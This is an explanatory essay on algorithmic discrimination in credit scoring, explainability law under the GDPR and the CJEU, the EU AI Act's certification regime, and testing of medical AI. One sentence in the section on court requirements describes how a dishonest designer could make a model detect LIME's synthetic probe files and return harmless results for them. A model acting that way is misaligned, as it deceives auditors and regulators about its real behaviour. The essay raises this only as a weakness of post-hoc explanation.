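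For a rough estimate of the effect from the printed rates, suppose the men's results stay the same and the women's false positive rate rises to 8.1%. The tree then wrongly approves 7.2% of all women, up from 1.4%. The DI is about 0.56 if the tree approves no more high-earning women than before. If it approves all of them, the DI is 0.75, which is still below the American threshold. The error rate for women rises from 6.2% to at least 7.2%, so the error ratio improves only because the tree makes more mistakes about women. The false negative rates, which were almost equal, probably diverge, this time at the expense of men.

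Besse defends the correction against Goglin, who in 2021 compared only the error rates and opposed raising the DI because it would push women into excessive debt. Besse finds this somewhat paternalistic, and he has a point, since the bank already takes such risks with men. But Goglin's worry is reasonable, because at least 55% of the additional women approved in the calculation above earn less than $50,000. A low income doesn't mean they would default, and the data can't show how many would.

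Besse calls the result the least bad solution because there is no single quantity to minimise. The bank has to record people's sex to correct for it, so they lose some privacy. Pruning the tree reduces accuracy, and the lower threshold costs the bank money. A statistician can calculate the thresholds once somebody has decided which rates to equalise. It is a political choice whether a lender should compensate for a gap in incomes that it didn't cause, and whether it should do so by approving more women or fewer men. Besse wants the provider to set out such choices in the system's documentation. He suggests that the bank would benefit from an "ethical" image, but this is a surprisingly weak incentive for him to rely on, since he expects companies to abandon good intentions under financial pressure.

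### How much accuracy does a readable model lose?

The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then explaining them afterwards. When the variables are meaningful, as in a loan file, she thinks a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one. She also points out that an explanation can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because an explanation that was could replace the model. In Statistique et Société, Saporta adopts her distinction between interpretability, which comes from simplicity, and explainability, which usually comes after the fact.

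Besse's example supports her more than his remark about lost accuracy suggests. On 8,000 test files, the two-point gap means the pruned tree makes about 160 more mistakes than the forest, roughly 1,280 instead of 1,120, which is too many to put down to chance. But a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time. The forest improves on this by 11 points and the pruned tree by 9, so the readable model keeps most of the improvement. The gap might narrow with a better readable model or widen with a better opaque one, such as the gradient boosting that came first in the census study.

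A difference of two percentage points in accuracy can still matter. A bank with 100,000 applications a year would make 2,000 more wrong decisions, some at its own expense and some at the applicants'. Besse nevertheless chooses the pruned tree, which he thinks loses little accuracy, so he and Rudin give much the same advice on credit. He has to support his argument that complex subjects need opaque models with examples from other fields.

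### What the courts now require

In 2022 Besse thought that only Article 22 of the GDPR protected a refused customer, and that it didn't oblige anyone to explain the decision to her. Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR required an explanation, because it clearly mentions one only in its preamble. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Selbst and Powles's 2017 argument that the rights in the regulation together require an explanation in practice. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that three of the regulation's articles demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The disagreement was largely over what that phrase means.

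The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that the Vienna administrative court held she was entitled to at least the data behind the score, the mathematical formula and the values used in it.

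According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, an algorithm alone is not a concise or intelligible enough explanation. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggests telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is similar to giving her Besse's nearest case with the opposite decision.

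The judgment also limits how far companies can rely on trade secrets to withhold information. A company that wants to keep something confidential must show it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The CJEU adds that national law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. In 2018, French banks could leave protected secrets out of their explanations. They can no longer assume that claiming secrecy is enough to do so.

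The right to an explanation covers automated decisions, so a bank may argue that its loan officer makes the decision and only consults the score. That defence was already weaker by then, because the Court had held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act has since added its own right to an explanation for many high-risk uses.

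The ruling doesn't forbid opaque models, but a duty to describe what the company actually did is easier to meet with a readable one. The weights of a regression are the rule the bank applied. A LIME analysis, or a decision tree trained to imitate an opaque model, describes a different model that usually gives the same answers. A dishonest designer could exploit this. LIME relies on altered files, so she could build a model that recognises unrealistic files and gives harmless results for them.

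An accurate explanation can also leave discrimination hidden. In Besse's example, changing only the sex on the form made little difference to the regression's decisions. A bank could therefore truthfully tell many refused women that a man with the same file would also have been refused, and that they would have got the loan if they worked ten more hours a week. None of them would learn from this that the model had a DI of 0.25. The corrected tree creates the opposite problem for the bank, because if a refused man with a score between the two thresholds asks which of his data would have changed the result, the true answer may be his sex.

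## Certifying AI under the AI Act, with medicine as the test case

A refused borrower is unlikely to learn from an explanation or a paired test that a model treats women worse than men, so somebody has to examine the model itself, preferably before a bank uses it. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires such an examination for what it calls high-risk systems. It follows the method the EU has long used for toys, lifts and medical devices, in which the manufacturer shows that its product meets the legal requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it throughout the EU. Besse analysed the European Commission's draft of April 2021. Legislators changed that draft before adopting it in 2024 and amended the Act in July 2026, and these changes address some of his criticisms.

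### How a system gets its CE mark

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, for which EU safety law already requires an outside check (the product route). It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, hiring, education, policing and the courts (the listed-use route). The provider (the company that builds or sells the system) can avoid the listed-use route if it judges that its system poses no significant risk. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, wonders whether providers should have that much latitude. The exception excludes systems that profile people, such as those used for credit scoring.

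A company that sells a credit score to banks must manage the system's risks throughout its life, examine its training data, keep logs, and design the score so that a loan officer can understand and overrule it. It must also test the score's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and describe all this in the technical documentation. The company then does the conformity assessment itself, to check that the system meets the requirements. Under the official text, available in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), it verifies its own quality management, compares the documentation with the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plan for later monitoring match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the score in an EU database.

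After the sale, the provider must monitor how the score performs and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, mentions an exception for models that keep learning, if the provider planned and documented the changes from the start. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, the training data and sometimes the source code, and most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

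On the product route, a notified body usually does the check. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such work, and it examines the AI as part of the inspection the product already needs. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need a notified body, when the provider hasn't fully applied official standards.

Besse found it surprising that a lift with rudimentary logic needs outside certification, while systems that influence who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence do not. His example fits the final Act less well, because the draft counted programs with fixed rules as AI, whereas the final definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output, which probably excludes his lift. Since July 2026, software that only makes a service more efficient, for instance by deciding which lift answers a call, doesn't count as a safety component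 either, unless its failure would endanger people. The Act also bans predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. But a lift whose AI controls the brakes still needs outside certification, while a reoffending score that also draws on other evidence does not. The difference exists because the legislators added AI to existing inspections, which covered lifts but not credit scores, and that hardly justifies it.

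### Besse's reading of the draft

Besse liked much of the draft Act. Article 10 requires a thorough study of the data before anyone trains a model, which he sees as a return from full automation to the slow and costly work of statisticians. It also allows providers to use sensitive data to look for bias, which ends what he calls a form of hypocrisy. The logs required by Article 12 make it possible to notice when a system has deteriorated and to retrain or stop it. Article 13 requires information on performance for different groups, and Article 15 makes providers declare how accurate their systems are. He expected designers to stop pursuing tiny gains in accuracy, as contestants do in online prediction contests, and to look for a model that meets several requirements at once.

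His main complaint was about the draft's treatment of discrimination. The Commission's 2020 white paper mentioned the principle of non-discrimination 16 times, and the draft's preamble repeated it, but the articles no longer stated it explicitly. They also didn't prescribe a measure of bias or require anyone to reduce it. The information in Article 13 was for the deployer, such as a bank or employer, and not for the person affected by the decision. Environmental impact appeared only in the preamble and in an article on voluntary codes, although storing years of logs consumes resources.

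Besse put most of his hope in the documentation. A borrower refused a loan can hardly prove that an algorithm discriminated, but Article 11 requires the provider to show that its designers did what was technically possible to make the system safe, accurate, transparent and non-discriminatory. He called this a reversal of the burden of proof. In his 2020 article on health, Besse and his co-authors described it more exactly as an obligation of means, so the provider must prove that it took suitable measures, but not that nobody suffered discrimination. For listed uses, he added, only the deployer receives information through this reversal. It protects the affected person only if an independent party can audit the documents.

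This assessment still overstates what the draft does. Besse writes that the provider must give the deployer the full documentation, but under Article 11 that documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, and a deployer such as a bank receives only instructions for use. The reversal also has little effect in court. EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof only once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and a borrower lacks those facts. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

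### What the law now provides

The final Act still prescribes no measure of bias, but Article 10 now requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10 concerns data, however, and in Besse's credit example the logistic regression had a much lower DI than its training data. A provider that examined only the data would not see that the model had widened the gap between groups. The performance figures in Article 13 might not reveal this either, because the final text requires them for each group only "when appropriate", and a model can make fewer mistakes about women and still favour men. Article 9's general duty to manage risks to fundamental rights ought to cover the model's decisions, but it doesn't specify a test.

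*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved the permission to use sensitive data to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A bank that buys a score may now use such data to check it for ethnic bias, although Article 4a doesn't require this. The bank must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and it must delete them after correcting the bias. Taken literally, these last two conditions make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the bank's calculation.

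People affected by AI-assisted decisions have gained several rights. Deployers of AI systems for the uses listed in the Act will have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone whom such a decision significantly harms can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a loan officer made the final decision. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, but it offers neither compensation nor a ruling on the individual case.

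Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use, setting out who could be harmed and what they would do about it. Ho-Dac welcomes this but regrets that it covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks and others that use credit scores, and users of risk scores for life and health insurance. An ordinary company whose software rejected Khadija, the job applicant in the Le Point article, would not have to make the assessment.

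Besse also asked who apart from the deployer could read the documentation. Article 77 gives access to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as France's Defender of Rights. The European Union amended it in July 2026 so that these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must supply them without undue delay. If the documents don't settle the matter, the bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. This is close to the independent reader Besse wanted. The option of a test is important because a provider may leave an embarrassing result out of its file. His environmental criticism mostly stands. The Act calls on standards bodies to work on energy use but doesn't require providers of high-risk systems to weigh it against the benefits.

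Most of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A system already on the market by the relevant date remains exempt until its design changes significantly, and its provider may keep selling copies. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without an assessment, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Articles 85 and 86 were not postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so it is unclear whether a borrower can already rely on Article 86.

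### Standards and self-assessment

The EU postponed the requirements partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write these harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Besse (2021), in *Statistique & Règlement Européen des Systèmes d’IA (AI Act)*, warned that the lack of a standard for measuring discriminatory bias would undermine Article 13. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC has been drafting a standard on managing bias.

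Such a standard could specify which ratios to report and with what margin of error. It is less clear how engineers could decide whether a DI of 0.7 is acceptable, because that depends on its justification. Ho-Dac asks whether technical standards can secure fundamental rights, and concludes that they must at least take those rights into account. Besse doubted that the authorities would choose among the dozens of bias measures. France's national testing laboratory, LNE, published a certification scheme in 2021, but it covers a company's design process for AI, not the finished system.

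In the memorandum accompanying its draft, the Commission argued that self-assessment, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, was reasonable while the technology was changing quickly and few people knew how to audit it. This argument has some merit, because an inspector without an agreed measure of bias could do little more than check that the paperwork was complete, and an outside certificate might then give a discriminatory score undeserved credibility. Notified bodies are also not entirely independent, because the providers pay them. The *La Croix* article was too harsh in stating that the Act provides for no checks before deployment, since a credit score does get one, though only from its provider.

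But the Commission's argument depends on enforcement, which is weakest where Besse's findings are most worrying. Authorities rely partly on complaints, and people disadvantaged by proxies seldom know it. National authorities also started work late, which was another reason for the postponement. Ho-Dac would have required checks by notified bodies at least for listed-use systems deployed on a large scale. This seems a sensible compromise, because a large bank's credit score affects far more people than a small firm's hiring tool. The Commission could move in that direction without a new law, because Article 43 empowers it to extend outside checks to the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

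### Medicine and the outside check

Medical AI mostly takes the product route. In France, Besse expected GMED, a subsidiary of LNE, to check medical systems as a notified body. ANSM, the medicines safety agency, would be the notifying authority, which designates and supervises notified bodies. The Haute Autorité de Santé assesses devices for reimbursement by public health insurance and asks manufacturers how they made sure that their AI is reliable, robust and fair.

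The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, but kept medical devices. G_NIUS's *AI Act* (2026), a page on the French government's e-health portal, therefore gives August 2028 as the date when the requirements start to apply to these devices. Notified bodies that already check devices may also assess their AI under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching requirement in the Act. It may not lower the overall level of protection, which should prevent it from accepting clinical safety rules as a substitute for checking for bias.

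A patient benefits from a stricter check than a borrower but has fewer rights under the Act:

| | AI in a medical device | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | Usually a notified body | The provider |
| Requirements apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer must inform the person | No | Yes |
| Explanation under Article 86 | No | Yes |
| Impact assessment under Article 27 | No | Yes |

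The exceptions are medical uses that also appear in Annex III, such as emergency triage.

### Bias, consent and liability

In a 2020 article, Besse, Castets-Renard and Aurèle Besse-Patin of McGill University gave reasons to look for bias in medicine too. People of European ancestry made up 96% of genomic databases in 2009 and still 81% in 2016, and most of the change came from sequencing in China. Treatment adapted to a patient's genes will therefore work less well for people of other ancestries.

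More representative data would not prevent every bias. The article cites an American algorithm that guided care for some 70 million patients and selected black patients for extra help less often than equally ill white ones. It predicted future spending, which was lower for black patients. Checking who was in the data would not have revealed the problem, because the bias came from the designers' choice to predict spending.

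French law requires a patient's free and informed consent to treatment. A bill then before parliament would also have required doctors to tell patients how the algorithm worked, and the authors doubted that doctors always could. In one passage they call for a ban on opaque algorithms in medicine, but later they accept deep learning for reading scans if the patient knows the risk of error, much as a surgeon explains the risks of an operation. The later position is more workable, since a ban would exclude some of the most useful systems. The law that France adopted in 2021 requires less, because doctors must make sure that patients know such a system was used and, where relevant, are told the resulting interpretation, but they don't have to disclose error rates under its terms.

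The authors thought that liability had changed little. A doctor owes the patient careful treatment but not a cure, and is liable only if a negligent mistake causes harm. This leaves open whether it is negligent to follow a certified device that turns out to be wrong, or to overrule one that was right. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to hold the manufacturer liable. It treats software as a product, and an injured patient has to prove a defect but not negligence. The directive doesn't cover discrimination, so it doesn't help borrowers.

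### Test samples and real patients

A notified body depends heavily on the manufacturer's tests, and Besse warns that such tests are often too easy. If researchers test a model on a random part of one hospital's scans, the test scans come from the same machines and operators as the training scans and are prepared the same way. Suppose the hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients. A model could learn to recognise that scanner's images, do well on the test and fail in a hospital with other equipment. Besse wants test data to resemble the data in real use, including their defects. His own credit-scoring model wasn't tested this way, because he split the census records at random. That is fine for a demonstration, but it doesn't show how the model would do with next year's applicants.

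The 2020 article describes a study in which researchers measured 5,000 proteins in 17,000 patients and predicted heart disease and diabetes better than the usual clinical models. They selected the proteins on the same data they used to train the model, so the result needs confirmation on other patients. The final Act partly addresses Besse's concern, because Article 10 requires data that suit the geographical and practical setting in which the provider intends the system to work. But even a perfect test sample shows only how well a model reads scans, so researchers need a trial to find out whether patients do better when doctors use it.

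In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026), Gommers and colleagues report a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the news site ecancer, interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

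The two detection rates are shares of all cancers, including those diagnosed between screenings. For every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and 26 appeared later. After a 12% drop, an AI group of the same size would have 23 later cancers. With a detection rate of 80.5%, screening would have found about 95. The rate is therefore higher mostly because screening found about 21 more cancers, and much less because three fewer appeared later. Earlier treatment may save some of the women with these additional cancers, while others may have had slow tumours that would never have harmed them. Distinguishing between the two requires longer follow-up.

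A hospital could learn none of this from a CE mark, which means the device meets the legal requirements and can be obtained without a randomised trial. The Swedish trial compares screening with AI to the screening women would otherwise have had, and its results reflect how radiologists react to the software, including when they trust it too much or ignore it. The women came from ordinary screening, so the sample resembled real use, at least in Sweden. Lenders could copy this design only in part, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, whereas a missed cancer is usually found eventually.
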